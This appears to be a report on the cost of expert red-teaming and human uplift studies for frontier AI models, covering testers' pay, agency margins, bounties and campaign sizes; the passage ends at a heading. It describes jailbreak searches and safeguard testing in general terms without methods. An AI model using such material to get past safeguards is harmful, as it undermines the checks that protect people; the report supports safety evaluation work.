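# What expert red-teaming and human uplift studies cost in the testing of frontier AI models

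## What are expert red-teaming and human uplift studies, and what has to be paid for?

Expert red-teaming and human uplift studies test whether a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, could help people cause serious harm. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology, chemistry or computer security try to draw harmful help or behaviour out of a model and report what they find. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. AI developers and outside bodies run both, mostly around a model's release, and much of the cost is people's time.

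Testers can also use benchmarks, which involve fewer people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a model answers by itself and that anyone with access can run again on later models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, sorts tests in a similar way. Benchmarks and red-teaming examine the model itself, while controlled trials measure how it affects what people can do.

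### One laboratory question, tested three ways

Take a harmless problem. The cells in a culture dish have stopped growing, and someone wants to know why.

A benchmark is a set of many problems that specialists have written in advance, each with an accepted answer. The model answers without help, a program usually marks the answers, and the result is a score. To test a new model, the tester runs the same problems again and pays for little more than the computing.

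A virologist with a free afternoon and the same model approaches the problem differently. She types it in, finds the first reply generic, adds the details a colleague would ask for, and continues until the advice becomes useful or wrong. If the model refuses, she asks in other ways. Her report may describe a risk that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark, but it cannot show how much the model helped, because there is normally no control group of comparable people attempting the problem without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study based on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, makes the same point about red-teaming in general. Developers organise such work in campaigns. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) uses that word only for a specifically scoped effort to test one model or system.

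For an uplift study, researchers might give the problem to 120 people who have never worked in a laboratory. They randomly assign 60 to use the model and the internet, and 60 to use the internet alone. Each group is an arm of the study, and random assignment makes the study a randomised controlled trial (RCT). Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 18 people in the model arm get the cells growing again, against 12 in the internet-only arm. The uplift is 10 percentage points (30% against 20%), or a ratio of 1.5. With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck, so researchers calculate beforehand the trial's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

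In a desk trial, participants work on paper or at a computer, for example to write down a diagnosis, while in a wet-lab trial they handle living cells. Studies measure novice uplift by testing beginners, and expert uplift by making the same comparison among trained biologists. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

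The labels overlap. In its companion brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum lists a 2024 RAND study as both red-teaming and a controlled study, because a team can play the attacker and still have a comparison group.

### Why developers pay for tests with people

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* notes that many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to checking their models for dangerous biological capabilities. The thresholds in these frameworks often concern the help a model could give people. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, one threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another covers systems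 that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly distinguishes people with minimal expertise from highly skilled actors.

A threshold in those terms refers to the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they would achieve otherwise, and an uplift study is the most direct way to measure that difference. The result depends on the baseline. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, whereas many trials use a comparison group that has only the internet.

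Cybersecurity fits this scheme less well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists lower barriers to entry for malicious actors among the risks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The criterion, however, was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Testers can study this ability by letting the model work alone, with specialists to build the targets and check the results.

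The outcome of a test can decide whether a product goes on sale. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the level it calls High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. That wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

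Benchmarks used to provide more of the evidence about risk. A model that did worse than specialists on specialists' questions was unlikely to replace one, so a low score counted as evidence of low risk. This reasoning stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of troubleshooting questions, even within their own specialities. According to a post on the site of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, models now beat experts on most of these biology benchmarks, so benchmarks alone are insufficient for assessing risk. Anthropic (2026) came to the same view when it revised its policy in February. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

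A model's high scores do not show how much it would help a person, who has to get the advice out of the model, recognise when it is wrong and, in a laboratory, carry it out by hand. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on desk tasks as novices with the internet alone, but that the models often did better by themselves than the novices using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a wet-lab trial by the research group Active Site, which found no significant gain in completing the main sequence of tasks. The novices' lack of manual skill was only part of the reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe a later analysis of the transcripts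 by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

METR acknowledges in its post that trials with people measure the model and the user's skill together, so they may understate what practised users could achieve a year later. A trial that finds the model helped little is therefore less reassuring than it looks, and developers have reason to keep paying for red-teaming and benchmarks as well.

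### The items on the bill

Specialists' time is the core of a red-teaming budget, but the budget also has to cover work before and after the testing. OpenAI says it first decides which risks matter and whom to recruit for its campaigns. It chooses which versions of the model the testers will see, writes instructions and provides an interface. Afterwards it sorts the findings and turns the usable ones into automated tests. OpenAI mentions a limitation that clearly affects price: as models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

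Benchmarks also need specialists, to write the questions and to provide a human score for comparison. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used each had 15 to 30 minutes per question. In studies of expert uplift, the specialists are the participants, and the budget may not be enough to hire them. One of Paskov's interviewees, who studied the use of AI in legal work, recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

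The most obvious cost of an uplift study is participants' pay. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people on their written tasks by the hour with no reward for good answers, so those people had little reason to cheat. There is also the cost of advertising for participants, and of screening and training them before they start.

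It is easy to underestimate how much staff time a study needs. According to the METR post, whose author helped run the Active Site trial, the trial took the dedicated focus of four people for more than a year. It also used an independent statistician to assign participants, two coordinators to carry samples so that assessors would not know which arm each sample came from, and a three-member committee to decide who had attended enough sessions.

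A wet-lab trial also needs premises and materials. Active Site worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which is designed for moderately hazardous biological work, with separate space for each arm. It supplied reagents, measuring instruments, and laptops and phones that let it control what each arm saw online. An ethics board had to approve the protocol, and every participant took biosafety training. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and authorised publication.

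Vetting and security add to the cost, since the testing can itself produce knowledge that would help an attacker. OpenAI addresses this risk by controlling the information, restricting access and managing disclosure, all of which takes staff. Access to models may also require the developer's cooperation. In Active Site's trial, for example, the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The last expense is the computing needed to answer every question from a benchmark, a red-teamer or a participant.

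A study's all-in cost is its whole budget, including staff, premises, materials, oversight and participants' pay. Participants' pay may be a small part of that total, so comparing one study's pay with another's all-in cost is meaningless.

### Money, calendar time and delay

Testing also takes time, which is a separate constraint from money. According to the METR post, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment, whereas a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was in progress. In discussing the wet-lab trial it supported, Anthropic also complains that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

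The post also argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, and that cost matters less than people assume. Its author has first-hand knowledge but also an interest in the claim, since the post advertises vacancies at Active Site. The shortage is also hard to separate from cost, because scarce operations managers are expensive to hire.

A developer that holds back a model until a test is complete gives up the revenue the model would have earned in the meantime. This loss does not appear in any study's budget. If a release would bring in an extra $1 million a day (an invented figure), an eight-week wait would put off $56 million of income, some of which would still arrive later. Running the trial while the model is already on sale avoids this loss, but people then use the model before the results are known.

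### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost is what an organisation must spend to run a test at all. A marginal cost is what one more participant, or one more model, adds. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the marginal cost per participant and *n* the number of participants, the total is *F* + *cn* and the average per participant is *F*/*n* + *c*. With invented figures of $1 million for *F* and $3,000 for *c*, a trial with 100 people costs $1.3 million, or $13,000 each, and a trial with 200 people costs $1.6 million, or $8,000 each. Dividing a trial's budget by its number of participants therefore overstates the cost of adding another, which is still $3,000, at least until the trial needs more rooms.

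According to the METR post, most of the Active Site trial's costs are fixed, and once a team has recruited participants, giving them another model to use is straightforward. This holds when participants may use whichever model they like, as they could in this trial. Measuring each model's effect separately requires a separate arm for each model, with its own participants. Testing another model after the trial has ended also requires a new group. The table applies this to a wet-lab trial, with entries inferred from published designs, not from any organization's accounts.

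| Item | One more participant | One more model, same participants | A new model after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, ethics and biosafety review | almost nothing | little | less than the first time, if the protocol stays the same |
| Laboratory space and instruments | nothing until the rooms are full | nothing | weeks of use again |
| Study staff | some supervision | little | weeks of work again |
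| Participants' pay and materials | full cost per head | nothing | full cost for a new group |
| Specialists' assessment of results | a little per head | little | full cost again |
| Vetting, security and model access | one more check | a new access arrangement | checks and access again |
| Computing | that person's use | any extra use | a new group's use |

Nearly all the cost of a benchmark is the fixed cost of writing and checking its questions, and testing another model adds mainly computing costs. Less of the cost of red-teaming is fixed. A developer can reuse its interface, instructions and contracts, but specialists must spend more hours testing each new model.

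### How much of this is public

Few organisations publish what they spend on these tests, and many publish little about the tests themselves. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers expected never to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. The team approached 53 experts, of whom 16 agreed to talk, and only one of those worked for an AI company. Outsiders can't estimate participants' wages without knowing how long they worked, and one interviewee complained that the reports developers issue with their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

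The available cost figures vary in reliability. Some are totals published by people who ran the work, such as the $1.9 million that the METR post gives for the Active Site trial. Others are estimates by people close to the field, such as the same post's figure of about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The rest are calculated from published study designs. For example, Active Site's 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total (153 × 37 × 4). Multiplying those hours by an assumed wage gives a rough figure for pay, which is only as reliable as the assumed wage.

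## What are specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity paid to test models?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired 50 academics and other professionals to test it. For *OpenAI's red team*, in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them and found that most had earned about $100 an hour. Each tester worked 10 to 40 hours, which at that rate comes to $1,000 to $4,000. The group included a chemical engineering professor, a lawyer in Nairobi and a community-college English teacher, and Murgia mentions no difference in pay between fields.

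Developers now also hire specialists through agencies that advertise hourly rates. Most of the 2026 figures come from one of these agencies, Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI models. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Specialists with rare skills may privately negotiate more than the advertised rate. Many of Mercor's listings are for training or grading models, so they indicate the market price of a biologist's hour but don't show what developers pay for safety tests.

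### Biology

Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* listing, from about June 2026, offered $65 to $70 an hour for safety work. It was open to people in the United States who had or were studying for a doctorate. They would write specialist prompts, judge whether a model's answers were accurate and handled sensitive content properly, and classify conversations under set guidelines. This is safety testing only in a broad sense, because the duties did not include trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Red-teaming experience was welcome but optional.

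Mercor has since closed that listing and directs applicants to its standing *Biology Expert* network, where past projects have paid $70 to $105 an hour. Members contribute to training and general evaluation by writing research problems with reference answers and grading experimental designs that models have produced.

Other listings of this second kind offer more. Mercor's *Research Biologist* (2026), posted on 1 June, offered $80 to $150 an hour for reviewing scientific reasoning, and required a doctorate, a publication record and two years in industry. Mercor's *Biology Expert*, a separate advertisement from May with the same title as the network, offered biology and biophysics researchers $125 to $225 an hour to write difficult problems for 8 to 20 hours a week. A biologist at the top of that range would earn more than three times the safety rate.

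FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, aims to pay contractors rates similar to Mercor's, equivalent to about $50 to $100 an hour. These contractors, who may be graduate students, write and review evaluation tasks or complete them to provide a human baseline. Participants in uplift studies can earn similar amounts. Mercor's *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)* offered $100 an hour plus incentives.

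### Chemistry

Mercor's *Chemistry Expert (PhD)* listing has the same safety duties as the biology one and the same pay of $65 to $70 an hour. A reposted copy showed 121 people hired that month, which suggests that the rate was high enough to attract chemists. Mercor also advertised vacancies for chemists without a safety label, offering $60 to $80 for a general network, $65 to $90 for chemical engineers and $70 to $100 for computational chemists.

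The best-paid chemistry listing, Mercor's *Chemistry PhD* from about May 2026, offered $90 to $130 an hour for designing evaluation tasks, writing grading criteria and checking models' answers. This work was again for training and general evaluation. The chemist had to be fluent in the programming language Python and work 40 hours a week in San Francisco for six months. Over 26 weeks, that comes to 1,040 hours and pay of roughly $94,000 to $135,000. Part of the higher rate presumably pays for the programming skill and the move to San Francisco.

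### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most listings for red-teaming in the strict sense. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, posted in July 2026, offered $70 to $84 an hour for designing adversarial prompts, finding ways past safeguards and documenting the weaknesses. The work covered biosecurity, fraud and misinformation as well as cybersecurity. Applicants needed five years of relevant professional experience but only a bachelor's degree. In March, Mercor's *AI Security Analyst* (2026) listing offered $50 to $111 an hour for red-teaming models and agents. Trajectory Labs, a smaller company, was paying $50 to $80 an hour in November 2025 for two months of full-time red-teaming on a leading laboratory's unreleased products.

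Mercor's third field-specific safety listing, *Cybersecurity SWE*, paid software engineers $60 to $90 for the same prompt-writing and annotation that the biologists and chemists did. A background in offensive security (finding and exploiting weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission) was helpful but not required.

Jobs that require expertise pay more. Mercor's *informatics security consultant* (2026) listing, posted on 28 May, offered $100 to $150 an hour to people with hands-on experience of penetration testing, malware analysis or similar work. They would read conversations that an AI system had flagged and decide whether the user was doing legitimate security work or preparing an attack. Their labels would improve safety classifiers, but the work is not red-teaming.

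Lyptus Research offered less for work that also requires offensive skills. Its *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, with a deadline in March 2026, advertised up to $100 an hour for cybersecurity professionals to attempt security tasks, so that researchers could time them and compare AI systems against the results. People could also take part as volunteers.

### Safety work does not pay more

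The table gives the rates that Mercor advertised in 2026, divided by the kind of work.

| Field | Safety testing and other safety work, per hour | Other work, mostly training and grading models, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | $65–70 | $70–225 |
| Chemistry | $65–70 | $60–130 |
| Cybersecurity | $60–90 for prompts and annotation; $100–150 for labelling flagged conversations | $70–90 |
| Red-teaming of models, across fields | $50–111 | |

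The advertised rates don't show a premium for handling dangerous subjects. In November 2026, Mercor gave its average contracted rate across all professions as $90 an hour, well above what it offered biologists and chemists for safety work. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor pays up to $150 an hour to poets and up to $250 to a dermatologist. Specialists in national security do no better than the scientists. Mercor offers them $47 to $90 an hour for safety annotation in its *Strategic Risk & Analysis (National Security/Defense)* listing.

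Experience explains the differences in pay better than subject does. The $65 listings were open to doctoral students with no background in AI, while the $150 ones required publications and industry experience, or a record of breaking into systems.

The right figure for a budget depends on how senior the testers need to be. A doctoral student can probably tell whether an answer would mislead a beginner, but judging whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, as some of the developers' thresholds require, takes someone far more senior. For that kind of test, the $125 to $225 that Mercor offered biology and biophysics researchers is probably the better guide, although they were not doing safety work and the best-known people in a field may charge more.

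### From the expert's pay to the client's price

The developer pays more per hour than the expert receives, mainly because the agency keeps a share. Sacra's *Mercor*, an investment research firm's profile of one such agency, puts contractors' pay at 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying financial details obtained by The Information, puts it at about two-thirds. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

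The client's hourly price is the expert's hourly pay divided by the share of the client's money that reaches experts. If that share is two-thirds, a biologist paid $70 an hour costs the developer about $105 an hour. Across Sacra's range of shares, the cost is between $100 and $117. These shares are averages over all of Mercor's business, not just safety testing, and a large customer may get better terms.

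On the same assumptions about the agency's share, a developer in 2026 pays $98 to $105 for an hour of an expert's time, about the same as the $100 OpenAI paid for testing GPT-4 in 2022, ignoring inflation. The expert receives $65 or $70 of that, about a third less than OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI also had to find and manage its own testers, while an agency does some of this work for its client.

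The agency's share pays for recruitment, among other things. According to Mint, applicants first have a video interview with an AI interviewer, and those hired must use time-tracking software. Mercor requires the software partly because it has caught some contractors using AI to criticise the AI. Mercor also offered up to $280, four hours' pay at the top rate, for referring a successful applicant to the biology safety listing. The full $280 would add $14 an hour over a 20-hour assignment.

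Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on its employees' salaries, which exclude contractors' pay. An agency that sells human judgement therefore also has computing costs to recover from its clients.

茄子 reports that Mercor forecasts its gross margin will rise to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If that came entirely from charging clients more for the same hour, they would pay about $130 in 2027 and $159 in 2030 for an hour with a biologist who earns $70. Mercor attributes the expected rise to growth and a changing mix of business, so hourly prices may rise much less.

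#### One assignment worked through

Suppose a developer hires a biologist through an agency for 20 hours of testing at $70 an hour. The agency also pays for an hour of onboarding, as in Mercor's *Cybersecurity Experts* listing. Someone at the developer has to brief the biologist and read the findings, which we assume takes four hours.

Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a salary of $158,400 for a biosafety red-teaming specialist at OpenAI, which is $76 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours. Adding an assumed 30% for benefits and payroll taxes brings the cost to $99 an hour.

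| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist's pay, with onboarding | 21 hours × $70 | $1,470 |
| Agency's share, assumed to be one-third of the client's price | $1,470 ÷ ⅔ − $1,470 | $735 |
| Developer's own specialist | 4 hours × $99 | $396 |
| Total | | $2,601 |

The developer spends about $130 for each of the 20 hours of testing, nearly twice what the biologist earns per hour. Computing, legal work and any extra security would add to this. A 10-hour assignment would cost more than $130 per hour of testing if briefing and onboarding took just as long.

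Employing a tester directly avoids the agency's share but commits the developer to a full year. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's specialist costs about $206,000 a year, which would buy 1,961 agency hours at $105, so an employee is cheaper only if there is almost a full year's work. The OpenAI specialist also leads the biosafety red-teaming, which makes the job more senior than testing.

### Vetting, insurance and secrecy

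Some listings restrict who may apply, which may raise the pay. Mercor's *Molecular Biologist* listing, from about May 2026, offered a flat $105 an hour to a biology PhD who had to be a "U.S. person" living in one of the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The work was grading answers and writing evaluation criteria, and Mercor preferred people who could read research close to biosecurity. The rate was 50 to 60% more than the biology safety listing paid.

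The gap may have other causes, since the two jobs differ and $105 is also the top of the ordinary biology network's range. But Mercor's *Biosafety Specialist* listing supports the idea of a premium, because it offered the same $105 under the same nationality condition for laboratory operations work that did not require a doctorate. If the biologist's qualifications had determined the rate, the two listings would probably have offered different pay.

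Biologists with the right nationality may earn a premium for vetting, but there is little sign that security engineers do. Mercor's *Cybersecurity Experts* listing required applicants to pass an enhanced background check, yet the rate was $70 to $90, with the same upper limit as the cybersecurity safety listing that mentioned no such check.

A government security clearance is a bigger hurdle than any of these conditions. In the United States, people cannot apply for one on their own and need a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them. A developer whose tests involve classified information has to choose from the limited number of specialists who already hold a clearance, or wait while others go through the process.

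Mercor's troubles suggest that identity checks are worth paying for. Sacra relays Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments and of suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network. Mercor says that it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. In 2026, attackers also compromised the company's platform through third-party software, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. A developer that sends questions about pathogens through an agency has to plan for such a leak. It can keep the testing on its own systems or audit the agency's, but both options take staff time that hourly rates don't include.

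Hourly rates also don't show the cost of insurance. Mercor engages its experts as independent contractors, who in the United States generally buy their own health insurance, pay the employer's part of payroll taxes and earn nothing between projects. A fee of $76 an hour is therefore worth less than OpenAI's salary at the same hourly rate. If a client also wants the contractor or the agency to carry liability insurance, whoever buys it has to recover the premium through the price.

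It is even harder to tell from these rates how secrecy affects pay. Under the standard terms in Mercor's listings, the work does not involve access to a client's confidential information. A developer that shows outsiders an unreleased model needs stricter terms, and may have to pay specialists for the limits those terms place on their other work or publications. Trajectory Labs offered at most $80 an hour, although its red-teamers did see unreleased products.

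### Payment by result

Under an hourly contract, the developer bears the risk that a search finds nothing. If a chemist spends 20 hours trying to get harmful help from a model and fails, the developer still pays for those hours, but it gets a record that a competent person searched for that long without success.

Paying by the task shifts some of the risk to the specialist. In July 2026, Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026) listing offered cybersecurity experts $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task to help train and evaluate models. That equals 19 to 24 hours of work at Mercor's average rate of $90 an hour. An expert who needs 40 hours earns only $44 to $54 an hour, and one whose work doesn't meet the required quality may earn even less. Mercor also offered top performers a weekly bonus and the possibility of moving to hourly pay, which suggests that good specialists don't want to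 accept this risk for long. FutureHouse pays some work by the hour and some by the task, and sets its task payments to give roughly the same $50 to $100 an hour.

Specialists who compete for a bounty take on nearly all of the risk, because the developer sets a target, such as a reliable way past a model's biological safeguards, and pays only those who reach it. OpenAI runs a bounty programme like this for biology. The programme needs staff even when nobody wins, because someone has to screen entrants, review submissions and judge whether a claimed success is real. At OpenAI, the specialist on $158,400 a year does this work, and OpenAI counts experience of managing a bounty or similar programme as an advantage for applicants.

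An example with invented figures shows why bounties look cheap. Suppose a developer offers one prize of $20,000, and 100 people each spend 30 hours trying to win it. If one succeeds, the developer has paid $20,000 for 3,000 hours of work, or less than $7 an hour. If the developer had hired experts through an agency for the same hours at $70 an hour, the experts' pay would have been $210,000 and the agency would have charged the developer about $315,000. If nobody had won the prize, the developer would have paid no prize money and all 100 entrants would have gone unpaid.

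A specialist can earn $2,100 for thirty hours of work at $70 an hour, so one interested only in money should enter for a $20,000 prize only if the chance of winning is above 10.5%. With a chance of one in a hundred, the prize would have to be $210,000, which is what the 3,000 hours would have cost in wages. A bounty costs less than hourly pay when entrants overestimate their chances or want something besides money, such as a reputation, a job or an interesting problem. The volunteer option in the Lyptus Research study also relies on people's willingness to work for reasons other than money.

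As a developer improves its safeguards, each entrant's chance of winning falls, so a prize that attracted serious specialists for one model may attract few for the next. The developer must then raise the prize or accept less effort. It may not notice that effort has fallen, because the prize could go unclaimed whether 100 experts tried for a week or five people gave up after a few hours. To tell these cases apart, it has to record how long entrants spent and what they tried.

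Hourly pay also gives the developer more control over what gets tested. The developer can ask a virologist to spend a day on one narrow question and write up partial failures. People competing for a prize have reason to try whichever approach looks quickest, and no reason to report a weakness that falls short of the target unless the rules also reward it. Public contests create the same incentives, although those that divide the prize money among many entrants spread the financial risk more evenly.

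## What does a red-teaming campaign cost for one model?

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 is the simplest case to price. If OpenAI paid all 50 testers the $100 an hour that Murgia reported, and each worked 10 to 40 hours, they earned between $50,000 and $200,000 in total. It may have paid less, because some of OpenAI's testers decline payment, according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* (autumn 2024). The money also covered much more than tests for dangerous science. Over six months, the testers checked whether GPT-4 would produce toxic language or gender stereotypes in Farsi, and whether it would help with plagiarism, cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

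OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, counts more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers and experts. That is about 12.5 hours each, close to the bottom of the GPT-4 range, so OpenAI seems to have expanded red-teaming since GPT-4 by recruiting more people rather than asking each for more hours. At $100 an hour, the fees would be about $500,000.

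### Pricing the disclosed hours

Mercor's 2026 listings suggest a low rate of $70 an hour, the most it offered biologists for safety work, and a high rate of $225, the most it offered biology researchers for any work. The table applies both rates to GPT-5 and to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the number of experts for that model. An outside assessment published in September, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, gives the figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 ("CB" stands for chemical and biological).

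| Campaign | Testers | Hours | Fees at $70 an hour | Fees at $225 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all subjects | over 400 | over 5,000 | $350,000 | $1,125,000 |
| GPT-5, biologists looking for jailbreaks | 19 | about 380 | $26,600 | $85,500 |
| GPT-5, planning of violent attacks | 25 | 313 (assumed) | $21,900 | $70,300 |
| GPT-5, tests by FAR.AI | a team | 80 | $5,600 | $18,000 |
| Mythos Preview, biology | over a dozen (priced as 13) | 208 (assumed) | $14,600 | $46,800 |
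| Mythos Preview, chemistry | 2 | 32 (assumed) | $2,200 | $7,200 |
| Mythos 5.1, biology and chemistry | perhaps fewer than 10 (priced as 9) | 144 (assumed) | $10,100 | $32,400 |

The assumed time is 12.5 hours for each tester who worked on violent attacks, which is the GPT-5 average. It is 16 hours for each of Anthropic's experts, which is the time Anthropic allowed participants in its uplift trials of Mythos Preview. The red-teamers may have spent much more or much less.

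All 19 biologists in the GPT-5 campaign had PhDs in a biological field, and about half had tested earlier OpenAI models. They worked over 10 days through the API, the interface that software developers use, and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals), or one for every eight hours of work, so each report cost roughly $580 to $1,860 in fees. OpenAI judged that only three of the 46 contained specific information of practical use to someone developing a weapon, which puts the cost of a serious finding at $8,900 to $28,500. OpenAI says that a separate monitoring system would have blocked all three.

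Anthropic's panels were smaller and had a different task, which was to work with the model on a catastrophic scenario and then score how much it had helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4, Anthropic takes that as a meaningful sign that the model may be able to replace world-leading specialists. None of the experts gave Mythos Preview a 4.

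With so few experts, one or two opinions can matter a lot. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach that threshold, but objects that the finding relies too heavily on a few experts, with only three for chemistry, and asks Anthropic to recruit more. Fees are unlikely to be the obstacle. On the assumptions in the table, doubling the Mythos Preview panel from 15 experts to 30 would have added $16,800 to $54,000, though finding another 15 suitable people may be difficult whatever the fee.

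#### How many of the hours did OpenAI pay for?

OpenAI's figure of 5,000 hours may include people it did not pay by the hour. The system card describes a campaign on an online arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack. Participants made 28,367 attempts to get past the model's biological safeguards. If each attempt took five minutes, the campaign would account for about 2,360 hours. The card also describes several weeks of testing by more than 70 Microsoft security and safety experts, presumably on Microsoft's payroll. At the average of 12.5 hours per person, they would add another 875 hours.

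Excluding both groups leaves about 1,760 hours and cuts the fees to between $123,000 and $396,000. OpenAI may have counted neither group, in which case the figures in the table need no adjustment.

Headcounts need similar care. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on the model before its release. They were trying it on their own work, so pricing them as red-teamers would greatly overstate the campaign's cost.

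### The developer's own work

If staff spend four hours per tester on briefing and reading the findings, as assumed earlier, 400 testers would take 1,600 hours of staff time. That would cost about $158,000 at $99 an hour, the estimated cost of OpenAI's biosafety specialist. The review of Mythos 5.1 puts the equivalent wage of research scientists who combine biology and machine learning at about $150 to $250 an hour. At $250 an hour, the 1,600 hours would cost $400,000.

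When OpenAI set up a standing network of testers in 2023, it told applicants that they might work as little as five to ten hours a year. A tester who works five hours at $70 an hour earns $350, while the accompanying four hours of staff time cost $396. In return, the developer gets opinions from many fields and can call on testers who already know the routine.

Writing up the results also takes time for both the developer and the outside testers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared developers' arrangements for outside testing in November 2025. It reports that OpenAI writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings, sends it to the evaluator to check the facts, and has the final say over what goes into the system card. At Google DeepMind, internal experts review the outside testers' raw data, rate the severity of each harm and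 write the reports.

A campaign also usually covers more than one version of a model. A tester of GPT-4o told Sherwood News that OpenAI had asked for tests of five or six successive versions over three months. Some repeat tests check whether a fix has worked. If OpenAI had asked the 19 biologists to test a corrected GPT-5 for half as long as they had spent on the original, their fees would have risen by $13,300 to $42,750.

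Developers now automate part of the retesting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checking that known jailbreaks no longer work and using automated red-teaming models to try new attacks. These models adapt their attacks to Astra's answers over several turns. OpenAI therefore needs fewer specialist hours to confirm a fix. It still commissions outside testing, partly because people may try attacks that the automated models don't.

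### Contracts with specialist firms

Developers arrange much of the testing of a frontier model through agreements with organisations, not individuals. For GPT-5, SecureBio ran biology tests and some manual red-teaming, Pattern Labs tested cybersecurity, METR studied the model's ability to act autonomously, and Apollo Research looked for deception. FAR.AI and Gray Swan attacked the safeguards. Haize Labs, a red-teaming company, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid it for work on GPT-4o and that Anthropic was also a customer.

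The Future of Life Institute's comparison includes little about pay. Google DeepMind's entry is the only one that mentions it, and says that the company pays external evaluators for their time, without giving amounts. The comparison has more on access, which limits how many hours a firm can spend:

- OpenAI's longest continuous period of access before a release was between two and three weeks. Some evaluators received a version without safety training or filters. They need the company's approval to publish findings from before the release.
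- Google DeepMind allowed between three and five weeks, with safety filters off but with limits on the number of queries. Outside testers chose their own methods.
- xAI reported more than five weeks and access to a version without safety training. Its evaluators can publish after a company review, which may remove some material.

Other evaluators had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists three working days for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and eight days for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. An AI model compiled most of the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. miclchen also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

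These periods allow a rough estimate of a firm's labour costs during testing. Three people working full-time for three days work 72 hours in total, which costs $7,100 at $99 an hour or $18,000 at $250. Over 20 business days, the same team works 480 hours, which costs $47,500 to $120,000. The EU code also expects developers to give evaluators resources such as computing budgets and engineering support, so longer access costs the developer more too.

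#### Paying for the tests themselves

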